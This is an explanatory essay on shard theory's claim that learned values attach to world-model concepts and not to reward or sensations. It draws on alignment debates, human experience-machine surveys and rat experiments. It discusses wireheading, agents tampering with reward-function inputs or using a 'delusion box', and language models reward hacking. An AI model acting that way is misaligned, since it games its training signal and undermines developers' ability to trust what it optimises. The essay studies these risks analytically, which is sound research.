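# Do learned values attach to concepts in a world model, to reward, or to sensory input?

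## What the thesis says and what it denies

Shard theory is a research programme about how learning agents, including people and machines, acquire their values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started it in 2022. It builds on reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that uses a numerical score, called the reward, to make an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that led to high scores. Reward here means the score itself, not pleasure or praise, or, in an animal, whatever brain signal plays the same role. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the group, summarised the programme as nine claims in "Shard Theory in Nine Theses". The second thesis is about what learned values attach to. An agent trained with RL might come to value things in the world as it understands them, the sensations those things produce, or the reward itself.

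Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby who learns to like juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers the baby's innate reward circuitry, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink. Over time, this forms a juice shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it, so the juice shard may stay inactive until the baby sees a familiar bottle. The baby will also have shards for toys and adults, and may waver between them. On Chan's account, a shard makes a shared planning process favour some plans over others, which he describes as bidding, but does no planning of its own.

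In Chan's wording, the second thesis is that shards "care about concepts inside the agent's world model". On this view, the baby's juice shard favours plans that the baby's world model predicts will end with juice. It does not value sweetness itself or activity in the reward circuit.

### World models and latent concepts

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the standard picture of how an agent interacts with the world. At each moment, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the world's state, and then acts. Its policy is the trained system that turns its observations and actions so far into a probability for each possible next action. The meaning of "world model" is less settled, as Zhu acknowledges, and people have applied the term to both video generators and learned simulators. Here it means the agent's internal representation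 of the world and of what its actions would lead to.

A world model represents some things that the senses don't detect directly. When a parent puts the bottle down behind the baby, the baby can't see it but may still infer, from what it saw earlier, that there is juice there. This inferred representation is a latent concept. Such internal variables need not correspond one to one with the real state of the world, and Zhu's framework does not assume that they do.

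The second thesis assumes that capable agents have world models and learn them largely by prediction, not from reward. Chan calls this assumption uncontroversial. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves part of it by showing that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The paper's method recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know what chance of juice flowing the agent acts on when it tips a bottle. We give it a goal it can meet either by starting with the left hand and then getting juice at most *k* times in *n* tips, or by starting with the right hand and then getting juice more than *k* times. A competent agent starts with the hand that goes with the likelier outcome. As *k* rises from zero, the agent switches from the right hand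 to the left near the typical number of successes, and dividing that number by *n* gives an estimate of the chance. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, provided they reach each goal with more than half of the best attainable probability. The goals in the proof concern the real state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if they concerned only observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all. The proof therefore guarantees a world model in an agent that is good at fetching juice, but not in one that seeks only sweet sensations. It also leaves the question of values open, because the agents in both papers are given their goals.

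### How much the thesis claims

The thesis is about most shards. Chan allows that some seek or avoid particular sensations, so a baby who spits out anything bitter, whatever it believes the thing to be, is not a counterexample. An agent that gives reward a little weight is not one either, because the disagreement is over whether reward is the agent's primary value. In the comments on the essay, a defender of shard theory put the chance that agents end up basing their decisions primarily on some close correlate of reward at 2–5%, and the chance that they value reward at least somewhat for its own sake at about 60%.

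Chan's fourth thesis is that the reward function, the rule that assigns the score, is a poor description of what an agent optimises. This thesis depends on the second. Hardly anyone disputes that a trained agent *may* pursue something other than reward. Shard theorists go further and expect the divergence to be so large that it is a mistake to think of the agent as maximising reward. If most shards attach to things like juice, toys and adults, then shards that do not aim at reward determine most of what the agent does. In a rich environment with many possible actions, its behaviour will drift away from that of a pure reward maximiser. Chan's example is that most people do not spend their lives maximising pleasure.

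The textbook formula for RL can obscure this. Zhu states the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. That describes what the training procedure searches for, but the agent it produces may pursue something else. In 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two requirements for reward, that it supply the signals that update the agent and that it be what the agent tries to achieve. Shard theorists accept that reward is the update signal but deny that it is the agent's main aim.

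The two theses still differ. "Most shards" refers to the number of shards, whereas what an agent optimises depends on which shards prevail when they conflict. If an agent had ninety-nine shards for things like juice and one for reward, and the reward shard won every conflict, the second thesis would be true of that agent but the fourth would be false.

### Three rules for ranking plans

The alternatives are easier to compare as rules for ranking plans. Suppose that, for any plan *p*, the agent's world model yields probabilities for the latent states *z* that would come about, the observations *o* the agent would receive, and the rewards *r* that would follow at each step *t*. The agent could then choose the plan with the highest value of one of these:

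- the latent rule: $V_z(p) = \mathbb{E}[u(z) \mid p]$, the expected value of some function *u* of latent states, such as how much juice the agent drinks;
- the observation rule: $V_o(p) = \mathbb{E}[v(o) \mid p]$, the expected value of some function *v* of observations, such as sweetness on the tongue;
- the reward rule: $V_r(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \mid p\right]$, the expected total reward.

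These rules are idealisations, since a shard that activates only at the sight of a bottle doesn't compute an expectation over all possible plans. But they make the disagreement precise, and they lead to different choices in a made-up case. Suppose the baby is now old enough to understand what people offer it, and it receives three offers.

| Offer | Juice | Taste | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real juice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
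| Perfect simulation of drinking | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Electrode on the reward circuit | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The simulation is sweeter than any real drink, and the reward circuit responds to the sweetness. The electrode bypasses the tongue and stimulates the circuit directly. The child takes the real juice under the latent rule, because the other offers contain no juice. The child takes the simulation under the observation rule and the electrode under the reward rule.

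Even a perfect simulation loses under the latent rule, because the child ranks its options before entering, when it knows the simulator holds no juice. Once inside, the child would be sure it was drinking juice, but that later belief doesn't affect the ranking.

RL researchers recognize accepting either of the unnatural offers as a failure. Choosing the electrode is wireheading, which means triggering the reward signal directly instead of doing what normally produces it. Choosing the simulation is closer to what *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) calls tampering with the reward function's input. In practice, a reward function computes reward from observations alone, on the assumption that they track the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent that feeds it fake observations gets the reward without doing the task.

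The rules are older than shard theory. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses agents whose utility is the latest reward and agents whose utility is a function of their observations, and reports an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that both kinds will choose to deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose the agent assigns probability *P* to the box's existence, would get a reward of 1 by using it, and could get an average reward of *r* < 1 without it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and refusing it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore does better by using the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Exploration can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1.

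Hibbard's remedy is the latent rule. The agent first infers a model *q* of its environment from its history *h*, and then computes

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

The agent considers every hidden course of events that could have produced its history, values each one, and weights the values by probability. Hibbard illustrates this with his own dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content on their behalf because of what he believes about them, not because of anything he sees.

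Hibbard was addressing designers, who would write such a function into an agent. They would have to describe what the agent should value before it had learned anything, and the description might not match anything in the model it later learned. Shard theorists instead make the empirical claim that ordinary RL attaches values to latent concepts without anyone specifying them.

### The pointers problem

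One difficulty with valuing latent concepts is that people may never find out whether they got what they wanted. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats a human as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function defined mostly over variables they can't directly observe, such as trees, cars, and other people's happiness. People want those variables to actually have certain values. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. Tricking them into believing it would not give them what they hoped for.

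But the variables belong to the person's model, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world can satisfy or frustrate that value, and an assistant with a better model of the world will have no variable that corresponds to "ghost". The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and what such a correspondence is. Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless. The concept of a tree, for example, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and a mind with a very different model could recognise that pattern because it helps with prediction.

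Under the second thesis, "the baby values juice" is shorthand for "the baby values whatever its world model classifies as juice." That may include cough syrup and exclude juice in an unfamiliar carton. The thesis could be true even of an agent whose concepts match nothing its trainers had in mind.

### Why everyday choices do not separate the rules

In ordinary life, juice causes the taste and the taste causes the reward. Suppose the amount of sweetness is always a fixed multiple of the amount of juice, and the reward a fixed multiple of the sweetness. Then expected juice, expected taste and expected reward are proportional, so all three rules rank every plan the same way, including gambles. Whichever rule the baby follows, it prefers a full bottle to half a bottle and half a bottle to an empty one, so we couldn't tell which rule it follows even after years of watching it reach for juice.

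Only a choice that breaks the chain from juice to taste to reward can show which of them an agent values. Choosing real juice over the simulation counts against both the taste rule and the reward rule. Choosing the simulation over the electrode distinguishes the taste rule from the reward rule. For these choices to be informative, the agent must know that the chain is broken, have a concept of reward, and have some notion of how to get it. A baby with no idea what an electrode does will ignore it under any of the rules, so its indifference isn't evidence of whether it values reward.

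Even then, behaviour is limited as evidence. For any function *u* of latent states, one can define a function of observations and actions, $v(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[u(z) \mid o,a]$, by averaging out the latent states. By the law of total expectation, *v* has the same expected value as *u* under every plan, so an agent using *v* makes exactly the same choices as one using *u*, including those about the electrode and the simulator. In the example, *v* would give no credit for sweetness that follows climbing into a simulator. The table separates the rules only because it assumes a plain function of taste, and Chan's contrast with "raw" sensory experience suggests that he has such a function in mind. Telling an agent that uses *v* from one whose values really attach to juice would require looking inside the agent.

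### Chan's own appraisal

Chan writes as a sympathetic critic and warns that he is probably misrepresenting the group's beliefs in places. He takes the first three theses together: agents consist of shards, shards attach to concepts in a world model, and shards bid for plans in ways that RL has shaped. He strongly agrees that researchers should model agents' inner workings in more detail than the usual picture of a rational maximiser allows. He also agrees that capable agents have world models, and he raises no separate objection to the second thesis. He objects mainly to the fourth thesis, arguing that training selects for agents that pursue reward.

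Chan doubts the unit of analysis in the first three theses, the shard. At the end of 2022 nobody had given a precise definition of a shard, or a procedure for finding one in a description of an agent. Chan could not say how he would identify one in a neural network, or in himself. He speculates that he and the shard theorists disagree because the theory does not match his own inner experience well. The missing definition weakens the second thesis more than his mild treatment of it suggests, because a claim about most shards is hard to check when nobody can count them. The ranking rules partly avoid this problem, because they apply to an agent's choices whether or not shards are the right way to divide up the agent.

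Chan asked for experiments and a formalism, even a toy one. He thought it should be possible to find shards mechanistically in small RL agents, and Turner and colleagues soon took up the suggestion with a network trained to solve mazes.

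## The case for world-model concepts, and the evidence from people and animals

Before the maze experiments, the case for the second thesis rested on an argument about how a baby's brain would learn. Pope and Turner published it in 2022 and called their account of the baby speculative. They assume that the cortex starts out more or less random and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense and by reinforcement. On these assumptions, the genome can supply a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue but not a liking for juice, because nothing in a newborn's brain represents juice yet.

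### How a juice shard forms

A hungry baby waves its arms, and eventually some movement brings juice to its mouth. The inborn circuit then releases reward. Credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens, selects whatever was active just before. At first this produces little more than a reflex to grab a juice pouch that is in view, which doesn't help when the pouch is out of sight.

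Once the baby has a basic world model, it can believe there is juice behind it while seeing only a wall. If the baby then turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, the reward strengthens the link from that belief to turning round. Many such links build up over time. The baby's representation of juice activates all of them, and together they make up the juice shard.

The baby in this story never thinks about reward. It has no concept of its reward circuit, so credit assignment can't strengthen thoughts about it. By the time the child learns that it has a reward circuit and that an electrode could stimulate it, it already has shards for juice, toys and adults, and these determine how it responds. Its world model predicts that it would drink less juice if it were attached to the electrode, so the juice shard weighs against using it.

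Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring about dogs, and they object because they care now. Similarly, a commenter on Chan's essay said they had avoided cocaine all their life because they knew they would become addicted and didn't want to be.

### What the argument leaves open

A toy calculation shows how much depends on the order in which the baby learns its concepts. Suppose the probability that the baby reaches for a drink is

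$$\pi = \sigma(w_z x_z + w_o x_o + w_r x_r).$$

Here $x_z$, $x_o$ and $x_r$ measure how active three thoughts are: that there is juice, that it will taste sweet, and that reward will follow. Each weight *w* is the strength with which a thought pushes the baby towards reaching, and σ turns the total into a probability. After a reach that earns reward *R*, a simple RL algorithm called REINFORCE changes each weight by

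$$\Delta w_i = \alpha R (1 - \pi) x_i,$$

where α sets the speed of learning.

While the baby has no concept of reward, $x_r$ is zero, so $w_r$ doesn't change however much reward arrives. Suppose the concept appears once the baby already reaches 98 per cent of the time. The factor (1 − π) is then 0.02, against 0.5 when all the weights were zero, so each drink adds to $w_r$ only a twenty-fifth of what the first drink added to $w_z$. The increase is small because the older thoughts already make the baby reach almost every time. If the concept of reward had been there from the start, its weight would have grown as fast as the others. Even if the concept appears late, its weight can still catch up in unfamiliar situations, where the baby hesitates and (1 − π) is large. Turner argued that agents learn computations about reward only after they have learned others, but described this view as weakly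 held and later revised the argument for language models.

The formula also shows a gap in the argument that is unrelated to order. A baby that can infer there is juice behind it can probably also predict how the juice will taste. Both thoughts are active before it drinks, so the reward strengthens both, and credit assignment doesn't favour the juice over the taste. Turning round shows only that a latent concept can *trigger* an action, since a baby that wanted only sweetness would turn round on the same belief. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt the reward rule, if the concept of reward comes late, but no reason to prefer the latent rule to the observation rule.

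Pope and Turner accept that pleasure-seeking shards can form. Turner suggests that one might form when someone on the way to eat pizza thinks about how rewarding it will be, because the reward then strengthens that thought. The reward also strengthens their thoughts about the shop and the wallet, and Turner expects values around reward to stay secondary in most people. But Turner also guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

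This is a larger concession than it looks, because the choice separates a thing from the experience of it, as a test of the thesis must, and Turner expects a preference for the experience. Pizza may be an unusually easy case, since people want it mostly for its taste. The same guess about a friendship would be much less plausible.

Steven Byrnes, who models the brain as a large learning system steered by a smaller inborn one, described disgust as a mixed case in a comment on Chan's essay. On his account, the disgust reaction, with its muscle movements and feelings, is inborn, while the concept of disgust belongs to the learned world model and varies between cultures. People also learn which situations and ideas set off the reaction, so the thought of licking an armpit can disgust someone who has tasted nothing. But the learned part feeds into a brainstem circuit that also receives tastes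 and smells directly, so a foul taste can produce disgust without any learning. The same aversion therefore responds to both concepts and sensations, and there may be no fact about which it attaches to.

*Shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay responding to Chan's request for comment from neuroscientists, argues that conditioning can make people want something they have no concept of, and that it need not create a concept. A child may reach for a juice box simply because juice boxes have come with sweetness before. That child isn't ranking outcomes, so none of the three rules describes the child's behavior.

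### Would people enter the experience machine?

The best-known human test is a 1974 thought experiment in which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they would stay for life and not remember having entered. Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. But the machine also extends the perfect simulation from the child's three offers to a whole life, and someone who followed the plain observation rule or the reward rule would choose to enter it.

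Most people say they wouldn't enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 84 per cent preferred reality. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would refuse and 13 per cent said they would enter.

Some of these answers don't bear on the question. About a third of the students who refused had rejected a premise of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers are no better at accepting the premises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr (2018) found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople failed to imagine the scenario as described.

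A preference for the status quo could also explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. His readers start in reality, so those who value reality and those who dislike upheaval give the same answer. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario to separate these motives. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation and that they could now unplug. Those who value reality should leave the machine, while those who prefer the status quo should stay.

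De Brigard varied what the students were told about their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some were told nothing, while others were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail or rich artists in Monaco. Weijers wrote a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither is the status quo. Boris has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Cosker-Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) then changed the story so that both lives were equally happy.

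| Scenario | Study | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | De Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, really a prisoner | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable | Weijers | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy | Cosker-Rowland | 81 | 90% |

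The first two rows allow a rough estimate of status quo bias. Suppose some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay wherever they start. The 54 per cent who unplugged would then be the first group and the 16 per cent who entered Nozick's machine the second, leaving 30 per cent who stay where they are. With only 24 students in a group, the 54 per cent could easily be off by 20 points, and the two studies used different students and different wording. Still, status quo bias seems to explain a good part of the refusals to enter the machine, though not all of them.

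Weijers's own breakdown supports the same conclusion. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the Boris scenario. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Choosing for a stranger probably weakens status quo bias too, so the bias may account for more than 12 points. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still offers status quo bias and risk aversion as alternatives to Nozick's explanation.

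The Boris results can be reconciled if people value both what really happens to them and what they experience, and add the two values together. If both lives feel equally good, even a slight preference for real friends and achievements decides the choice. If the machine is vastly more enjoyable, the same person may choose it. Cosker-Rowland argues that many people hold a view of this kind, and cites De Brigard's finding that far more people chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant jail than when it meant life in Monaco.

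The survey behind the 90 per cent figure gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. But people indifferent between the lives should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. The result is good evidence that most people don't rank lives by experience alone, though we can learn little from it about how much weight they give to anything else.

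In a 2018 study, Weijers asked 140 American adults about a machine that was much more enjoyable than ordinary life, and 42 per cent said they should accept a place in it. He told another 101 that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them said they should accept. This increase would fit the latent rule well if people stay out for the sake of particular people, whom they value as such and not for the experience of their company. But a mixture that gives heavy weight to experience would also produce an increase, because a life outside without friends is lonelier.

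Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that only 29 per cent of their participants would accept the machine, whereas 53 per cent would accept a pill that gave them pleasant feelings while leaving their perception of the world intact. The pill is like a mild version of the electrode, since it adds pleasure without taking away any juice. The latent rule by itself gives no reason to take the pill, so those who accepted it presumably care about pleasure to some extent. They may also care about real things, because taking the pill doesn't require giving any up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly warns against treating the two scenarios as versions of one choice.

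The surveys are evidence against a pure observation or reward rule in most adults. They don't show that the latent rule dominates, and they don't establish whether people who enter the machine want the experiences or the reward that goes with them. They also provide little evidence about where the preference for reality came from. *Shard theory is it true for humans* points out that people probably get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from others. An adult may refuse the machine because of what parents and teachers said about living a real life, even if nothing like the juice mechanism produced that value. The preference may not be stable either. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* includes a teacher's report that all but one student in a class wanted to enter for life.

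### Lever presses, salt and electrodes

Experimenters can change how much a rat values an outcome and see whether its behaviour changes too. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, often by letting the rat eat some and then giving it an injection that makes it ill. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. It should press less than before if it was pressing because it expected that particular food, but just as much if past reward had only made pressing a habit.

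Adams (1982) found that rats that had earned 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets were devalued, but rats that had earned 500 did not. The lightly trained rats were acting with the outcome in mind, while the others had formed a habit. This shift to habit has been hard to reproduce in people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to induce habits through extra training in five experiments and failed each time.

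A habit follows none of the three ranking rules. The lightly trained rats' behaviour shows that they represented what the lever would bring, but illness spoils the food, its taste and the expected reward together, so all three rules predict less pressing. A result from Balleine and Dickinson (1991) somewhat favours taste. After a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing until they had tasted the food again. Apparently they had to experience the food as unpleasant before its lower value affected their behaviour. If they had attached value directly to the concept of the food, the illness alone might have been enough to make them press less.

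Robinson and Berridge (2013) obtained a different result with salt. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, extremely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, which they found repulsive, and that when another appeared, they would get sugar water. The rats learned to keep away from the salt lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that induced salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever, before they had tasted any salt while deprived.

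Past reward can't explain this, because every earlier encounter with the salt had been unpleasant. The lever must have called up some representation of salt, which the rat's brain then evaluated according to its current needs. That representation could be of a substance or of a taste. If it is of a taste, the mechanism is simple, because the expected taste reaches an inborn circuit that treats salt as good when the body lacks it. This resembles Byrnes's account of disgust and slightly favours the observation rule over the latent one. The reward rule also remains possible if the same circuit lets the rat predict a reward it has never received.

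The result is awkward for shard theory whichever rule is right. Chan summarizes the theory as saying that all values descend from past reinforcement, yet these rats wanted salt before anything had reinforced approaching it. A shard theorist could reply that salt deprivation is a context that affects behavior, just as hunger affects the juice shard. But the cases differ because past reward produced the juice shard, while no reward had produced the attraction to the salt lever.

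The experiments of Olds and Milner (1954) come closest to the electrode, one of the three things offered to the child. Rats with electrodes implanted in their brains could switch on the current by pressing a lever. One rat, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. Popular accounts add that such rats ignored food until they were close to death, but that finding comes from later work. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus a short daily period in which they could press for either food or stimulation, and some starved.

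These rats behaved as the reward rule predicts, since they gave up food for a signal that brought them nothing else. But a rat can learn to press the lever without representing reward as an outcome. The current strengthens whatever the rat did just before it, which is the role shard theorists assign to reward, so the rats may have formed a strong shard for pressing the lever. The rats also had no chance to consider the electrode in advance, whereas the argument against wireheading concerns agents that foresee what wireheading would do to them. Turner accepts that an agent that stumbles on its reward button early in training will learn to press it again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

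## The case for reward, and the replies to it

Chan argues that ordinary training selects for agents that pursue reward, even if they never come across a reward button. When an agent trains on only a few tasks, many features of the world track reward, and an agent that pursues one of them scores as well as one that pursues reward. As developers train more general agents on wider classes of tasks, fewer features track reward perfectly. An agent that pursues an imperfectly correlated feature will sometimes give up reward for it. Chan expects training to select against such agents, in favour of agents that directly optimise a representation of reward.

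Suppose 200 features might match reward, and each has an even chance of doing so in any one family of tasks, independently of the others. After *n* families, we expect 200/2ⁿ of them to have matched every time, or about six after five families and 0.2 after ten. Reward always matches itself, so it is never ruled out. Chan takes the intuition from work on image classifiers and similar systems, where rebalancing the training data and retraining removes many accidental correlations.

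The coin-toss analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is, because some features, such as "the tests pass", are part of how the grader (the automated process that scores the agent) computes reward. If such a feature has a 99 per cent chance of matching in each family, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. An agent can also combine features that would not survive alone into a pair that does, by aiming to pass tests when it writes code and to please the reader when it writes sonnets.

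Chan borrows a comparison from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in which treating reward as the agent's target is like Newtonian mechanics, and treating it as a chisel that shapes the agent is like general relativity. Treating reward as the target is a decent approximation in most situations but fails in some important ones. Newton's laws fail at very high speeds, and an agent's choices about its own reward signal may be a similarly extreme case. Chan also thinks that much of the case against reward relies on an analogy with people, which may not hold for the AIs we make.

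### Three replies to the selection argument

Turner had already answered a simpler version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The same is true of anything else that is necessary and sufficient for reward, so selection alone doesn't favor agents that value reward over agents that value one of these other things.

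This works well for one task but less well for many. Once the agent has to write sonnets as well as solve mazes, it can get reward without reaching the exit. The tasks still share something like "do what this grader scores highly", which is hard to tell apart from reward. Turner concedes that on a broad curriculum, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each specialised habit is strengthened only by its own task. But he adds that agents which just do the rewarded activities survive equally well.

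Turner's next reply is that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximise it. This shows that "we selected for X, so we got something that optimises X" is not a valid inference. It is weaker evidence that an AI won't try to maximise reward, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to work on, while an AI may well have a concept of reward.

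He also objects that learning updates an agent only on what it has tried. In the comments on Chan's essay, he imagines a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not biology, and who concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because armed wolves would be fitter. A defender of shard theory gave an example closer to RL. Suppose a glitch in a computer game gives a million points to any agent that performs 300 precise actions in a row. An agent that got each action right nine times in ten would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts, so training would never reward it for exploiting the glitch. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will discover elaborate ways of seizing their reward. It applies less to thinking about what the grader wants while doing an ordinary task, because an agent could easily try that during training.

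### Would developers stop it?

Byrnes raised a different objection in a comment on Chan's essay. Developers don't want agents that exploit their reward, and they choose the training method. Even if a training run favours such agents, the developers, who form an outer loop around training, can redesign the run.

Chan answered that developers need some way of judging the result. If they stop training when a second measure looks good, they are in effect selecting for the sum of the two measures. They may not have a second measure, since training directly on the measure they care about usually gives the best score on it. He added that his claim was about RL run to convergence, the point where further training no longer changes the agent. He would find the objection much stronger if it were that nobody will run RL for that long.

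Byrnes replied that nothing converges in the real world, because there is always something new to discover. Turner replied that the limit isn't well defined until someone specifies what data the agent sees and whether it can interfere with its own learning. He also denied that a stopping rule is like a second reward. Reward adjusts the agent after every attempt, whereas choosing the best of twelve finished runs supplies at most log₂ 12 (about 3.6) bits of selection.

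Turner is right that the second measure exerts much less pressure, although the pressure grows if developers keep changing the training until the measure looks good. Chan and Byrnes disagreed more about how likely agents were to exploit their reward than about how it would happen. By the end of the exchange, Chan thought it was quite likely by default but nowhere near inevitable, while Byrnes thought it was a possible failure that developers could avoid.

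### Agents that plan

Turner restricts his 2022 argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly after each attempt, as REINFORCE did in the baby's case, without learning to predict what the world will do. Some other methods guarantee a reward-maximising policy. Value iteration stores an estimate of the future reward from every state and repeatedly passes these estimates back to neighbouring states. If there is a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's current location, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replies that the guarantee requires the algorithm to cover every possibility, and a real agent that tried every action once would soon kill itself. He expects to reach similar conclusions about agents that plan with a world model, but thinks the answer depends heavily on how much of their computation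 is search.

Gwern, a writer on machine learning, objects that a model-free method can produce an agent that models its reward. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to choose left, and if the experimenter swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left until it is retrained. A network that remembers its past rewards and has trained through many swaps may choose the wrong lever five times after a swap and then switch, with no change to its weights.

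The network has learned to infer from its rewards which lever is the good one. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the network starts at odds of a thousand to one against a swap. Each unrewarded pull of the lever it believes is good multiplies the odds of a swap by four, so five in a row multiply them by 1,024, just enough to make a swap more likely than not.

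So the simplicity of the training method doesn't limit what the trained agent can represent. But we can't tell from the example whether the network values reward, because the levers provide nothing else, such as juice, that it could prefer.

The same problem affects Gwern's dispute with Turner over AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead and evaluating positions with a neural network. Gwern argues that enough search corrects any errors in the evaluation, leaving a system that optimises reward alone. As evidence, he notes that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because they are rewarded for winning and not for the margin. Turner replies that the system may be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. The sacrifices are evidence against a goal of capturing pieces, but they don't show whether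 the system pursues winning or reward, since in these games the reward is for winning.

Byrnes has an account of planning agents that makes the disagreement more precise. A learned value function scores the agent's plans and thoughts. Its inputs are latent variables in the world model, so even an abstract idea like "differentiate both sides of the equation" can have a value. Reward comes from outside and corrects the scores afterwards. Byrnes assumes some generalisation of temporal-difference learning, whose basic form is

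$$V(z) \leftarrow V(z) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(z') - V(z)\,].$$

Here *z* is the agent's representation of its current situation, *z′* is its representation of the next one, α is the learning rate and γ discounts the future. If the outcome is better than predicted, *V* rises. The agent uses *V*, rather than the reward itself, to choose what to do.

In the example of the child's three offers, suppose juice has a learned value of 1 and the unfamiliar electrode has a value of 0, so the child takes the juice. If the child later tries the electrode and receives a reward of 10, with α at 0.1 and nothing of value afterwards, the electrode's value rises to 1 after one use and 1.9 after two. The child then prefers the electrode. On Byrnes's account, an agent like this can come to want to wirehead but has no automatic incentive to do so.

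One critic pointed out that in standard RL, a value function is correct if it accurately predicts total future reward. An agent with a perfectly correct value function would therefore choose exactly as the reward rule does. Byrnes's agent follows something like the latent rule only because its values are wrong, or untested, in situations where reward and juice don't occur together.

### When the agent already has the concept

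Turner's argument from the order of learning does not apply to language models, which already know what reward is when RL begins because they first learn to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about RL. Turner withdraws the argument in a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, and gives three reasons why he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. First, RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Second, models have read that smart AIs always seek reward, and may act out this stereotype once they believe they are smart AIs. Third, he now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

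He still predicts that standard RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. To prove him wrong, a trained system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal. Its developers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. He also predicts that reward optimisation will not arise independently of stereotypes about AI. One way to refute this would be to get the same result from a model that had never read about AI.

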